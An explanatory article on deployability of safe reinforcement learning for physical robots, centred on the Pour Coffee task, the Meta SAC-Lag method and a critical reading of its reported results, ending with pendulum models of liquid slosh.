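# Deployability tests for safe reinforcement learning on real robots

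## What it means for a learning method to be deployable on a robot

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives scores, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Its best-known successes came in games and simulators, where a bad action does no physical harm. On a physical robot, a bad action can snap a part, ruin an object or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep such events within a stated limit. A deployability test checks whether a learning method, or the behaviour it produced, is fit for a real machine at acceptable risk and effort. A robot can do its job well and still fail such a test. Researchers use "deployable" in at least three different senses.

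### An arm that learns to carry a mug

For example, a robot arm might have to carry a full mug of coffee across a table and pour it into another cup. Perhaps ten times a second, a computer reads the *state*, which consists of the positions of the mug and cup and the mug's tilt and speed. It then sends an *action*, here a gripper velocity and a tilt speed. The *policy* is the learned rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The robot receives a *reward* after each action, a number that a human designer chose to reflect the task. It is slightly negative while the mug is far from the cup and clearly positive once coffee goes in. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the pour ends or something goes wrong.

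The arm receives an evaluation of what it did but no instruction about what it should have done. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as the distinctive difficulty of reinforcement learning. The arm therefore has to try things. *Exploration* means trying actions whose results are uncertain, and *exploitation* means repeating what has worked. An arm that never explores may settle on a slow, clumsy route, and one that explores freely will sooner or later swing a full mug. Feedback also comes late. If coffee slops over the rim near the cup, the cause may be a sharp acceleration a second earlier, and the algorithm must determine which of the ten actions in between caused the spill.

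### Adding a limit on harm

The plain mathematical form of this problem, the Markov decision process, has a reward and nothing else. The standard form for safe reinforcement learning, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), adds a second signal, the *cost*, which records violations of a safety constraint. Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, who trained a real arm to carry and pour coffee, set the cost $c_t$ to 1 when the state at step $t$ violates a constraint and to 0 otherwise. The problem is then

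$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_r^{\,t}\,r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c_t\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward (the *return*) among those whose expected total cost is at most the threshold $\varepsilon$. The discount factors $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$, between 0 and 1, give less weight to rewards and costs that are further in the future.

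The limit applies to an average, so it permits some violations. If an episode stops at its first violation and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a violation, and a threshold of 0.05 allows one spilled mug in twenty episodes. With discounting, the expected cost also depends on when violations happen, so a threshold on it is not a failure rate. Honari and colleagues set $\gamma_c$ to 0.6 in their simulated tasks, which gives a violation ten steps ahead a weight of about 0.006.

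A task can also have several limits at once. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives each constraint in the CMDP its own cost and threshold, so a splash on the table and a blow to the table can have separate limits. Some limits apply to the worst cases instead of the average.

### Three questions under one word

Honari and colleagues call a method deployable if it can learn on the physical robot without damage and without many tuning runs. The second condition is easy to overlook. A learning algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter usually fixes beforehand. The usual way to find good ones is to train repeatedly with different values, and on a real arm each of those runs causes its own spills.

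Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) report in *The Open Ant* that their small four-legged robot learned to walk from its own physical experience in about an hour. To choose the settings for one of the two algorithms, they first tested 100 configurations in simulation, with ten random seeds each. One trial took 80 minutes on the robot, so running all thousand there would have taken 55 days of continuous operation.

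Training on a real robot can also cause physical damage. A leg broke during the Open Ant trials and took ten minutes to repair. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained an arm to plug in a USB connector and counted unsafe events such as excessive contact force. Their best method still averaged 15 events in a three-hour session, or one every twelve minutes. This puts the robot at risk, along with anything within its reach and the staff who stop it, untangle it and set it up again.

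**Does a policy from simulation still behave on the robot?** Training in a simulator endangers nobody, so all the danger moves to the first real runs. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap belongs to one particular policy, and is the absolute difference between its expected return in each:

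$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right| .$$

A robust policy can have a small performance gap even when the simulator is crude. The worry is that training strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulated physics. Lupu and colleagues saw early policies that jittered the robot's feet very fast, which moved it forward in simulation but not on the floor. Later, with a better simulator, they trained 2,304 policies, picked ten with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 cm per second, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in roughly the right direction, but the best one in simulation came sixth on the robot. So a developer who trains many policies in simulation and deploys the top scorer may well miss the one that works best on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a failed transfer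 can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

Once a finished policy goes into use, the people at risk include customers, co-workers and passers-by who never agreed to take part in an experiment. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) treats approval for release as a separate step, in which new network weights need validation whatever process produced them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough scale for how far a policy has come, from level 0 (simulation only) through limited and diverse laboratory conditions, then confined and diverse real-world operation, to level 5 (a commercial product). Some four-legged robots on the market already use reinforcement learning for walking. But the scale records where people have tried a method, not how often it failed there, and Tang and colleagues note that many papers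 describe a single real-world trial. There are statistical methods for working out how many trials a release needs.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that some methods violate constraints throughout training but end with a policy that respects them, while others aim to be safe during training itself. A company that trains in a fenced cell and sells the result might reasonably prefer the first kind, but a hospital whose robot keeps learning among patients could not.

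### The demands of 2019, and what remains of them

Discussions of deployability usually start with *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. The nine requirements it lists apply to data centres and recommender systems as well as robots, but they closely fit the example of the arm with the mug.

| Demand in the 2019 list | For an arm with a full mug |
|---|---|
| Learn from fixed logs of an earlier controller | Recordings of a person steering the arm |
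| Learn from few samples on the real system | Every spill means a mop and a refill |
| Handle many continuous state and action variables | Camera images, joint angles, graded speeds |
| Never, or rarely, violate safety constraints | No spill and no collision, during learning too |
| Act on partial or shifting information | A fill level out of the camera's view; worn joints |
| Learn from a vague reward, or one with several aims | Speed against steadiness against wear |
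| Give operators an explanation | Why the arm tipped the mug early |
| Compute each action in time | A new command at every control step |
| Tolerate delays in sensors, motors and rewards | A mug that has moved on since the last image |

A year later, in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) moved learning from few samples to the top of the list of demands and simulated every demand except explanation. When they combined several in mild form, two leading algorithms of the time failed quickly.

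Parts of the 2019 list are now out of date. The shortage of samples is less severe than it was, though *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) still puts it first among the obstacles because most algorithms need millions of interactions. The Open Ant's more advanced algorithm took one action every 0.12 seconds, so its 80 minutes came to about 40,000 actions. The Ant is an easy case because it has oversized motors, legs that cannot collide and the ability to walk on its back. Handling a full mug leaves much less room for error. Still, Shithil and Liu also got useful policies within three hours per session, starting from 50 demonstrations. Their arm used two camera images plus force and position readings, which suggests that high-dimensional input is no longer a barrier in itself. Recorded data, which the list treats as a difficulty, has become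 a resource. Shithil and Liu trained the arm's recovery behaviour entirely on 200 recordings of a person steering it out of trouble.

A deployable method must still be safe while it learns. Shithil and Liu call unsafe interaction a key barrier to practical deployment, and their results support this, since events were only twelve minutes apart even in their best sessions.

Delays also still limit deployment, and they make the safety problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) points out that a late measurement gives a safety mechanism outdated information, so it can approve an action that was safe a moment ago but no longer is. The same survey finds no standard benchmark for learning under delay. Lupu and colleagues saw learning performance vary with the computer that ran the algorithm, and they suspect timing is the cause. Computation speed is a separate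 problem, and it is mostly solved for small networks. The safety check in *SEVI*, for example, takes 2.6 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond control step. Speed is a problem again for larger models, and Gao and colleagues describe systems that carry out one action while they compute the next.

The robot and its surroundings also keep changing during training. The Open Ant wore holes in its feet, and the dust it ground off the wooden floor changed the friction under them.

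The evidence on rewards is mixed. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success using the same reward formula and weights across all of its tasks, and moderate changes to the weights made little difference. This suggests that a method can work without a carefully designed reward for each task. The variety of starting states mattered most, however, and on a physical arm somebody has to arrange those states. The formula also handles unsafe states with a large penalty in the reward, which is a weaker safeguard than a limit.

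Explanation has moved least. Neither the Open Ant experiments nor *SEVI* measures it.

Resets and tuning burden today's experimenters and directly affect whether a method can learn on hardware at all, but neither has its own entry among the nine. After each failed pour, someone must refill the mug and put it back. *RL-100* (2025) lists automated resets among the critical requirements for learning on real robots. It also reports that most earlier systems needed extensive engineering, task-specific tuning or long training before they worked reliably.

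### Two policies with the same average

Papers on reinforcement learning commonly report average reward per episode, but that metric is not enough to answer any of the three questions. A small invented example shows why.

Suppose two finished policies for the mug task have each run for 100 episodes. The steady policy scores 8 every time and never spills. The hasty policy scores 10 in 80 episodes and 0 in the other 20, where it spills. Both average 8.0. If the operator allows at most one violation in twenty episodes, the hasty policy should not be released, but the average doesn't show this.

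If we subtract points for each spill, a fast enough policy can still make up for its spills with the reward from other episodes. With a 10-point penalty, the hasty policy drops to 6, but a third policy that spills in 10 episodes and scores 10 in the remaining 90 still averages 8.0 (900 points less 100, over 100 episodes). A CMDP avoids this by keeping the cost out of the reward and capping it separately.

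Suppose the first two records come from a single policy, the steady one from the simulator and the hasty one from the real arm, whose motors accelerate harder than the simulated ones. On the real arm, pours finish sooner and more coffee ends up on the table. Both records average 8, so the performance gap is |8 − 8| = 0. By that measure the policy has transferred perfectly, even though it spills in one episode out of five on the real arm and never spilled in the simulator.

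A finished policy's average doesn't show what happened during training. In the hypothetical coffee example, the steady policy may have wasted 300 mugs of coffee while learning and the hasty one 30. Success rates leave out the same information. Two of the methods that Shithil and Liu compared, one with no safety mechanism and one with a penalty for violations, finished with success rates of 0.71 and 0.70, but the first caused 56 unsafe events per session during training and the second caused 37.

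In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed counting violations of each constraint separately and tracking the counts during both training and operation. They also asked for worst-case results, such as a gripper's performance on the hardest object, since a factory needs a policy that works on all its robots.

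## The Pour Coffee test

In 2024, Honari and colleagues at the University of Victoria in Canada proposed a task called Pour Coffee to test whether a safe learning method is deployable. In the experiment, a Kinova Gen3 robot arm carries a mug of coffee from a home position to a set place and pours the coffee into another cup. The group also built a digital twin, a simulation that matches this specific setup, in the physics simulator PyBullet.

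*One-Shot Learning for Double-Shot Latte Art* (2026) describes pouring as a well-established benchmark for manipulation and cites work from 2011 in which a robot learned the task from a human's movements. Pour Coffee differs by counting a spill as a safety violation, just like a collision, so the learning method has to keep spills rare while it is still learning.

Honari and colleagues built the task to test their method, Meta SAC-Lag, which adjusts some of its safety settings during training. If that works, nobody has to run many trials with real coffee to find good settings first. The task is easier to defend than the results, mostly because of numbers that nobody published.

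### State, action and reward

At each step the policy receives fifteen numbers, three each for the mug's position, orientation and velocity, and for the goal's position and orientation. None of them describes the coffee, so the policy has no reading of how full the mug is or how the surface is moving, although liquid keeps moving after the mug has stopped. It can only learn to move the mug in a way that happens to keep the coffee in. It outputs four numbers: the mug's velocity in three directions and the speed at which it tilts around one axis.

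The reward has two parts, and the distance $d$ between mug and goal decides which one applies:

$$r=\begin{cases} r_1\,d+r_2\,\lVert\ddot X_{\text{cup}}\rVert+r_3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{spill}] & \text{if } d>5\text{ cm}\\[4pt] 10-|\phi_{\text{cup}}-\phi_{\text{goal}}| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\ddot X_{\text{cup}}$ is the mug's acceleration, $\phi$ is the tilt angle, and the last term in the top line is 1 when coffee spills and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are $r_1=-2$, $r_2=-0.05$ and $r_3=-1$. An experimenter can switch off the acceleration and spill terms.

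Suppose distances are in metres and angles in radians. The arm loses 0.8 points per step when the mug is 40 cm from the goal. An acceleration of 2 m/s² takes off another 0.1, as much as 5 cm of distance. A spill takes off only 1 point, the same as one step spent half a metre from the goal. Within 5 cm of the goal, the reward turns positive. If the pouring angle is 2 radians from upright, an arm that holds the mug upright over the cup gets 8 points per step, and an arm that tips it to that angle gets 10.

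This formula doesn't measure the coffee in the second cup. An arm that emptied the mug on the way over and then tipped the empty mug above the cup would still collect the full 10 points per step, so the constraint has to rule that out.

A violation is either a spill or a collision of the arm with itself or something around it. Each could have its own limit, but Honari and colleagues merge them into a single cost signal to keep the mathematics simple. Spilling a few drops on the table therefore counts as much as driving the arm into it. Either event ends the training episode.

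### How Meta SAC-Lag learns

The starting point is soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that trains two kinds of neural network. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic*, $Q_r(s,a)$, estimates how much reward will follow if the arm takes action $a$ in state $s$. SAC also gives the actor a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\alpha$. A high $\alpha$ makes the arm vary its movements, which helps it explore but also tends to spill coffee. SAC stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly, so it learns more from each minute of robot time.

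Honari and colleagues add a safety critic, which estimates the risk of a violation:

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[c(s)+(1-c(s))\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c(s_t)\Big].$$

An episode stops at its first violation, so the result lies between 0 and 1 and works as a discounted probability of failure. The simulated tasks use a discount factor of 0.6, so a spill that is certain to happen in one step gives a value of 0.6, and one that is certain to happen in three steps gives 0.22.

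A Lagrangian method then combines reward and risk in one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)-\nu\,(Q_c(s,a)-\varepsilon)\big].$$

The middle term is SAC's bonus for randomness. The multiplier $\nu$ sets how heavily risk is penalized, and $\varepsilon$ is the threshold that the average risk should stay under. In the ordinary version, SAC-Lagrangian, a person chooses $\varepsilon$ beforehand. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tuning this limit by hand for competing methods, and reports that too strict a limit can hurt performance without improving safety.

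Meta SAC-Lag tunes $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ with *metagradients*. A metagradient is the derivative of the outcome of a learning step with respect to a setting that influenced the step. It shows which way to move the setting so that the next step turns out better by some chosen measure. After every action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It stores what happened and updates the critics. There are two copies of each. For reward it uses the lower of the two estimates, and for risk the higher.
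2. It updates the multiplier, $\nu'=\nu+\beta_\nu(Q_c-\varepsilon)$, where $\beta_\nu$ is a learning rate. Estimated risk above the threshold raises the price, and risk below it lowers the price.
3. It changes the policy a little to increase $\mathcal{L}$ at the new price.
4. It draws a fresh batch of stored states and adjusts $\varepsilon$ according to how the updated policy scores on $\nu'Q_c-Q_r$.
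5. It adjusts $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to improve the updated policy's balance of reward and risk at the states where episodes begin. For this calculation it ignores the policy's randomness.

Both $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ start at 1.

Step 5 is meant to make exploration respond to safety, so that the arm moves less erratically where erratic movement is risky. In his master's thesis, *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Honari (2024) works through the derivatives and finds that this update is essentially the same as in RCPO-MetaSAC, one of the methods he compares against. The threshold could in principle influence $\alpha$, but only through a second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere for the type of network he uses. So the automatic threshold in step 4 sets Meta SAC-Lag apart.

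### What the automatic threshold does

The safety critic estimates a probability, which can't exceed 1, so with a starting threshold of 1 every policy satisfies the constraint, including one that turns the mug upside down straight away. The multiplier falls from the first update onwards. Any caution early in training comes from the multiplier's starting value, which a person has to choose.

Where the threshold goes next depends on the derivative in step 4. Write $g_r$ and $g_c$ for the directions in which a change to the policy's weights would most increase estimated reward and estimated risk. If the policy changes only slightly in one step, the formulas in the appendix by Honari and colleagues reduce to

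$$\Delta\varepsilon\ \propto\ \nu'\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r .$$

The threshold falls when the reward gained from extra risk exceeds the multiplier's penalty for it, and rises when the reward is smaller than the penalty. Under Honari and colleagues' formula, a high enough multiplier therefore loosens the threshold, although they describe the update as always pushing the policy towards safety. The threshold also stops moving roughly where the policy does, because the reward and penalty terms cancel there.

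In a CMDP, an operator uses $\varepsilon$ to set how much harm is tolerable. Here the algorithm derives $\varepsilon$ from its own estimates of reward and risk, not from what a café or a hospital could tolerate. Honari and colleagues say explicitly that they want the threshold to move to improve the agent's overall performance. That may well make training go better, but an operator who can accept one spill in twenty pours can't tell from the final value of $\varepsilon$ whether the robot meets that limit, and has to count spills.

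The short horizon of the safety critic makes the problem worse. Suppose a policy spills in every episode after 50 safe steps, and the safety critic is exact. Counting back from the spill, the critic's values are 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on. They add up to 1.5, so the average over the 50 steps is 0.03. After tuning, Honari and colleagues chose fixed thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 for their baselines, so this policy would pass all of them. The average only reaches 0.4 if episodes end within two steps. A learned critic may overestimate the risk, but it would have to overestimate the average by a factor of more than ten for the policy to fail.

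*RECREG* (2026) lists other discount factors for cost, from 0.9 to 0.99, in its Lagrangian baselines. With those values, the same hopeless policy would average between 0.18 and 0.78, so a threshold could detect it at least at the upper end of that range.

The automatic threshold would have to fall from 1 to below 0.03 to restrain that policy at a discount factor of 0.6. Honari and colleagues plot the threshold's path in the simulated tasks and report that it generally settled quickly. As long as the threshold stays above the estimated risk, the multiplier can only shrink, and the method behaves like a slowly fading penalty on risk. The size of that penalty then depends mostly on the multiplier's starting value.

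The starting multipliers for the simulated tasks were 10, 10, 100, 100 and 1,000. Honari and colleagues took these values from SACv2-Lag, their simplest baseline, which they had tuned, so Meta SAC-Lag benefits from another method's tuning runs. Their claim of "minimal" tuning is reasonable for the threshold, but the hundredfold range of multipliers suggests that no single default would work for every task. They don't report the starting multiplier for the coffee task.

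Other papers also set it by hand. *RECREG* uses starting values of 10 or 100, and *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses 1 or 0.001, again depending on the task. Other settings can also ruin a run. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), raising the actor's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 in a SAC-Lagrangian baseline cut the return on one goal-reaching task to about zero. Automating the threshold does not remove the need to tune that learning rate.

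Step 2 also looks fragile because it updates the multiplier after every action, using a replay buffer full of old behaviour. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes early experiments with SAC-Lagrangian in which very frequent updates from old samples made the multiplier overshoot and kept it from settling. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports pronounced oscillations during training in the same family of methods. Both results concern versions without an automatic threshold, so they only give reason to suspect that Step 2 has the same problem.

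### Five simulated tasks

Before the coffee task, Honari and colleagues compared Meta SAC-Lag with other methods on five simulated robots. In Humanoid-Velocity, a two-legged figure has to move forward without falling or exceeding a speed limit. In Franka DrawerClose, a mobile robot has to close a drawer without entering a forbidden zone. In Car-Circle2, a car drives in a circle between two walls. In Fetch PushTopple, an arm has to push a box without knocking it over. In Egg Manipulate, a robot hand has to turn an egg without dropping it or applying more than 20 newtons.

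The test compared Meta SAC-Lag with three baselines and with a variant of itself that uses a different, nonlinear rule for moving the threshold. The first baseline, SACv2-Lag, is the ordinary Lagrangian version with a fixed threshold. RCPO-SACv2 subtracts the weighted risk from the critic's reward estimate and trains the policy on the difference. RCPO-MetaSAC does the same and also tunes $\alpha$ automatically. Each table cell gives the return and then the violation rate, which is the share of recent episodes that ended in a violation.

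| Method | Humanoid-Velocity | Franka DrawerClose | Car-Circle2 | Fetch PushTopple | Egg Manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta SAC-Lag | 812.90 / 0.49 | 63.13 / 0.20 | 13.79 / 0.31 | 7.49 / 0.004 | 115.44 / 0.11 |
| Nonlinear variant | 712.72 / 0.67 | 54.02 / 0.30 | 13.95 / 0.29 | 4.98 / 0.17 | 109.95 / 0.14 |
| SACv2-Lag | 956.11 / 0.42 | 2.19 / 0.69 | 11.65 / 0.10 | −6.6 / 0.66 | 128.66 / 0.21 |
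| RCPO-SACv2 | 690.66 / 0.57 | −67.20 / 0.89 | 12.67 / 0.32 | 6.55 / 0.06 | 121.53 / 0.23 |
| RCPO-MetaSAC | 435.93 / 0.91 | −29.85 / 0.85 | 12.36 / 0.24 | 7.6 / 0.007 | 124.99 / 0.17 |

Meta SAC-Lag had the lowest violation rate on three of the five tasks. On the drawer task, it was clearly the best method on both violation rate and reward. On the egg task, it was the safest method but earned less reward than all three baselines.

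Meta SAC-Lag lost most clearly on the humanoid, where plain SACv2-Lag with a hand-tuned threshold earned a higher return and had fewer violations. In Car-Circle2, the same baseline had about a third of Meta SAC-Lag's violations and a return about 16 per cent lower, a trade most owners of the car would accept. The nonlinear variant also did slightly better than the main rule there on both measures, although Honari and colleagues write that the main rule did consistently better.

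It is hard to tell how much the automatic threshold contributed to the success. On the box-pushing task, RCPO-MetaSAC, which uses the same rule for the exploration weight $\alpha$ but a fixed threshold, did almost exactly as well. This suggests that the exploration weight was what helped. On the drawer task, RCPO-MetaSAC failed badly, with a violation rate of 0.85, which may be due to the fixed threshold or to the different way it trains the policy. Testing a version of Meta SAC-Lag with a fixed threshold and everything else unchanged would have settled the question, but none of the baselines is quite that.

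A violation rate of 0.49 during learning would be dreadful on hardware, because a real humanoid would fall or break its speed limit in about half its attempts. If the coffee arm had the same violation rate over 200 episodes, it would cause 98 spills or collisions. At three minutes each to mop up, refill and reset, that is almost five hours of cleaning. The drawer task's rate of 0.20, the method's best win, would still mean 40 such events in 200 episodes. Only the box-pushing rate, one violation in 250 episodes, seems tolerable for a laboratory. The coffee arm may or may not have done far better than the humanoid.

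### Four settings in simulation and one on the arm

Honari and colleagues used the coffee task to find out whether it is more practical to treat a side goal such as smooth movement as a constraint or to write it into the reward. An arm that jerks a full mug will spill the coffee, so a constraint against spilling should teach the arm to move smoothly without an explicit smoothness term. They trained Meta SAC-Lag with four combinations of reward and constraint in the digital twin and with one on the real arm.

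| Setting | Reward terms outside 5 cm | Events that count as violations |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation 1 | Distance | Collision, spill |
| Simulation 2 | Distance, acceleration | Collision |
| Simulation 3 | Distance, acceleration | Collision, spill |
| Simulation 4 | Distance, acceleration, spill penalty | Collision, spill |
| Real arm | Distance | Collision, spill |

They then ran the simulation-trained policies on the real arm as well, using copies saved at various points during training, and measured the gripper's acceleration and jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and bus passengers feel a lot of it when the driver brakes suddenly.

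The spill constraint lowered the jerk, while acceleration stayed about the same. The policies with extra reward terms succeeded more often, which Honari and colleagues attribute to more frequent feedback. The arm that only had to approach the cup without spilling therefore moved more gently than its reward required, but more of its pours failed. They consider this trade-off reasonable where violations have serious consequences. They show the success rates in a bar chart, but the text gives no figure for the drop.

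This is the most interesting result of the experiment, and it is plausible. The designer doesn't have to guess how many points a metre per second squared of acceleration is worth. *SLAC* (2025), a system for learning on real robots, takes the opposite approach. It adds penalties for large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force to the reward during training in simulation, and it reports that the same penalties worked in all of its real-robot tasks. If one set of penalties really carries over like that, avoiding the guesswork matters somewhat less.

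The cleanest evidence for the effect of the spill constraint is the comparison of Simulation 2 with Simulation 3, which differ only in that constraint. However, both include an acceleration term in the reward. No simulation combines a reward based only on distance with a constraint only on collisions, a setup in which nothing would encourage smooth motion. Without it, it is impossible to tell how much of the smoothness in Simulation 1 comes from the ban on spills.

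A lower success rate can also reduce jerk by itself, because an arm that creeps towards the cup and never arrives moves very smoothly. Comparing jerk only in successful pours would rule this out. Honari and colleagues also don't define success. If reaching the cup and tipping the mug is enough, the policy from Simulation 2, which was not penalized for spilling, could count as successful even if it spilled half the coffee.

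Honari's thesis is inconsistent about whether the spill penalty in Simulation 4 reached the reward critic. In the printed algorithm, a step that ends in a violation goes into a separate safety buffer without its reward, and the reward critic learns only from the main buffer. The spill penalty applies to exactly those steps, so if the program followed the printed algorithm, the penalty never reached the critic and Simulation 4 was the same as Simulation 3. The accompanying text says the main buffer stores all steps, in which case the penalty did count.

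The policy that learned on the real arm behaved much like the ones trained in simulation and achieved comparable results. Honari and colleagues attribute its slightly worse performance to sensor noise, motor limits and wear. This result supports learning on hardware, because Meta SAC-Lag worked on a real machine with a very simple reward. It also supports using the digital twin. If policies from the twin pour about as well on the real arm, a developer with this particular task could have trained in simulation without spilling real coffee.

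### What the real arm leaves open

Honari and colleagues don't say how many violations happened during training on the arm, or how many training runs came before the one they reported. These two numbers matter most under the definition of deployable they use.

They also don't report how many episodes or hours the training took, how often the arm spilled or collided, or how many pours each success rate is based on. Honari's thesis describes the whole experiment again, with more detail on the simulated tasks, but gives none of these counts for the real arm. Counting would have been easy. Shithil and Liu did so for their USB task in 2026, and their figure of 15 unsafe events per session is more useful to a buyer than a chart of jerk. The success rates could be based on five pours or five hundred, which would justify very different decisions.

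It is also unclear how spills were detected. The algorithm needs to know after every action whether a violation has occurred, so that signal must have come from somewhere. It could have come from a camera, a scale under the table, or a person pressing a button. The signal also had to distinguish spilling from pouring, since coffee leaves the mug in both cases. How spills were detected in simulation is unclear too, because PyBullet mainly simulates solid bodies and has no ready-made model of coffee.

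The main finding depends on how spills were detected. A simple method would be to infer them from the mug's movement, for instance by declaring a spill whenever the mug tilts or accelerates too much. That rule would in effect make the spill constraint a smoothness constraint, so the arm's smooth motion would be unsurprising and would show little about learning from real spills. If the signal came from actual liquid, the finding stands and is useful.

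Meta SAC-Lag was also the only method run on the arm. The simulated results give no strong reason to expect it to outperform other methods there, since a tuned baseline beat it outright on one task in five. Testing whether the automatic threshold helps on hardware would require training SACv2-Lag on the same arm, with the same starting multiplier and a guessed threshold. If SACv2-Lag spilled about as much, the automatic threshold would be unnecessary for this task. The experiment shows only that one method learned to pour on one arm, and Honari and colleagues reasonably present it as a step towards practical deployment.

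The starting multiplier isn't reported, so they may have found a good value in the digital twin before they switched on the real arm. That would be sensible and would have spared the robot some tuning runs. But they would then have met the second half of their definition, few tuning runs, only because they had a good simulator, and a laboratory without one could not count on the same result.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of Pour Coffee and no public code for it. The Victoria group's other method from the same year, which Honari also describes in the thesis, removes the threshold and uses the safety critic's estimates to shape the reward. The group tested it on seven simulated tasks, which did not include the coffee arm. The closest later work on a real robot is *One-Shot Learning for Double-Shot Latte Art*, in which a collaborative arm pours milk into coffee.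 That arm learned from a human demonstration instead of by trial and error, so its training did not require spills.

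## What carrying and pouring a liquid demands

The Pour Coffee policy gets no information about the coffee itself. This matters because coffee moves within the mug, whereas a solid load in a firm grip moves with the gripper. Coffee climbs the back wall when the mug speeds up and swings forward when the mug slows down. Two mugs can have the same position, tilt and speed, but the coffee can be calm in one and about to spill from the other because the mugs moved differently a second earlier.

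Robots seldom have a sensor that measures the state of the liquid they carry. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat this state as hidden in *Knowing What You Carry*, because measuring it directly requires a sensor inside the tank, which production vehicles lack. A camera above an open mug can help, but steam or the gripper may block its view.

### A pendulum in place of the coffee

An accurate fluid simulation of coffee in a cup can take hours (Cabral Muchacho, Laha and colleagues, 2022, *A Solution to Slosh-free Robot Trajectory Optimization*), so engineers often model the liquid as a spherical pendulum, a weight on a rod that can swing in any direction from a pivot that moves with the cup. In this model, the liquid's surface stays at right angles to the rod. When the cup accelerates sideways, the weight lags behind, and the rod and surface tilt together.

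For small swings in one direction, the equation is

$$l\,\ddot\theta=-g\,\theta+a ,$$

where $\theta$ is the rod's angle from the vertical, $l$ its length, $g$ gravity and $a$ the mug's horizontal acceleration. Gravity pulls the surface back to level and acceleration pushes it away. The equation has no damping, so a swing never dies down in the model, though it does in a real mug.

The rod doesn't correspond to anything in the mug. Its length makes the pendulum swing at the liquid's own natural frequency, the rate at which the surface rocks from side to side after a push. For a cylinder of radius $R$ with liquid of depth $h$, that frequency is

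$$\omega=\sqrt{\frac{g\,\xi}{R}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\xi h}{R}\Big)},\qquad l=\frac{g}{\omega^2},$$

in radians per second, with $\xi\approx1.84$, a constant that comes from the round shape. Narrow mugs slosh faster than wide ones. Depth matters little once the liquid is deeper than the mug's radius, because the tanh term is then close to 1.

The slosh angle $\beta$ is the angle between the rod and the mug's axis. The coffee rises up the wall by $R\tan\beta$ and spills when this exceeds the gap to the rim. Because $\beta$ is measured relative to the mug, tipping a stationary mug by 10 degrees brings the coffee as close to the rim as a 10-degree slosh in an upright mug.

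### A mug with 10 millimetres to spare

For example, a mug with a radius of 40 mm is filled with coffee to a depth of 60 mm, with 10 mm left to the rim. The coffee spills when $\tan\beta$ exceeds 10/40, or when $\beta$ exceeds about 14 degrees. The formula gives a frequency of 21 radians per second, or 3.4 swings per second, and a rod length of 22 mm.

If the upright mug accelerates steadily, the surface settles where $\tan\beta=a/g$. The coffee reaches the rim at 9.81 × 0.25, or about 2.5 m/s². If the same mug starts from rest with a sudden, constant acceleration, the solution is

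$$\theta(t)=\frac{a}{g}\,(1-\cos\omega t).$$

The surface swings past its resting angle to a peak of $2a/g$, so an acceleration of about 1.2 m/s² is enough to spill the liquid. Damping would lower the peak somewhat.

The way an acceleration begins therefore matters as much as its size, which is why jerk appears so often in work on liquids. In this model, an acceleration that builds up evenly over one full swing (0.3 seconds) causes no overshoot, so the mug can tolerate the full 2.5 m/s². Small pushes in time with the swing add up. An acceleration of only 0.4 m/s² that reverses direction every half-swing adds nearly 5 degrees each time and brings the coffee to the rim in under half a second. The acceleration penalty in some Pour Coffee settings would penalize this jitter about a sixth as much per step as the steady push, although both bring the coffee to the rim.

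An arm that picks an action ten times a second makes about three choices per swing of the liquid. A policy that wavers between two actions can easily match the frequency of that swinging.

### When braking causes the spill

If someone reaches across the table while the arm is carrying the mug, the usual safe response is to stop. Earlier studies of emergency stops for robot arms mostly assumed an empty gripper, so the arm could brake as hard as its motors allowed. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) asked what happens when the arm is holding water.

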